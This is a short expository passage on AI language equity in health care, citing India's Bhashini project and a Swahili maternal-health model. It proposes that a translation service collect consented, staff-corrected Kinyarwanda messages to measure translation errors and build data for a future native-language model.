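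Governments and developers are pursuing both translation and local-language models. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* describes Bhashini, India's national project for speech recognition and translation, and a Swahili language model for maternal and child health. Zamir and colleagues doubt that translation alone will reduce language models' bias against low-resource languages.

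A service that translates today could also collect data for a later native-language model. With patients' consent, it could keep the original messages, have bilingual staff correct a sample of the translations, and record the right answer for each. A few thousand such messages in Kinyarwanda would show how often the translator loses a symptom, and would provide the kind of sentences the KinyaMed team lacks.
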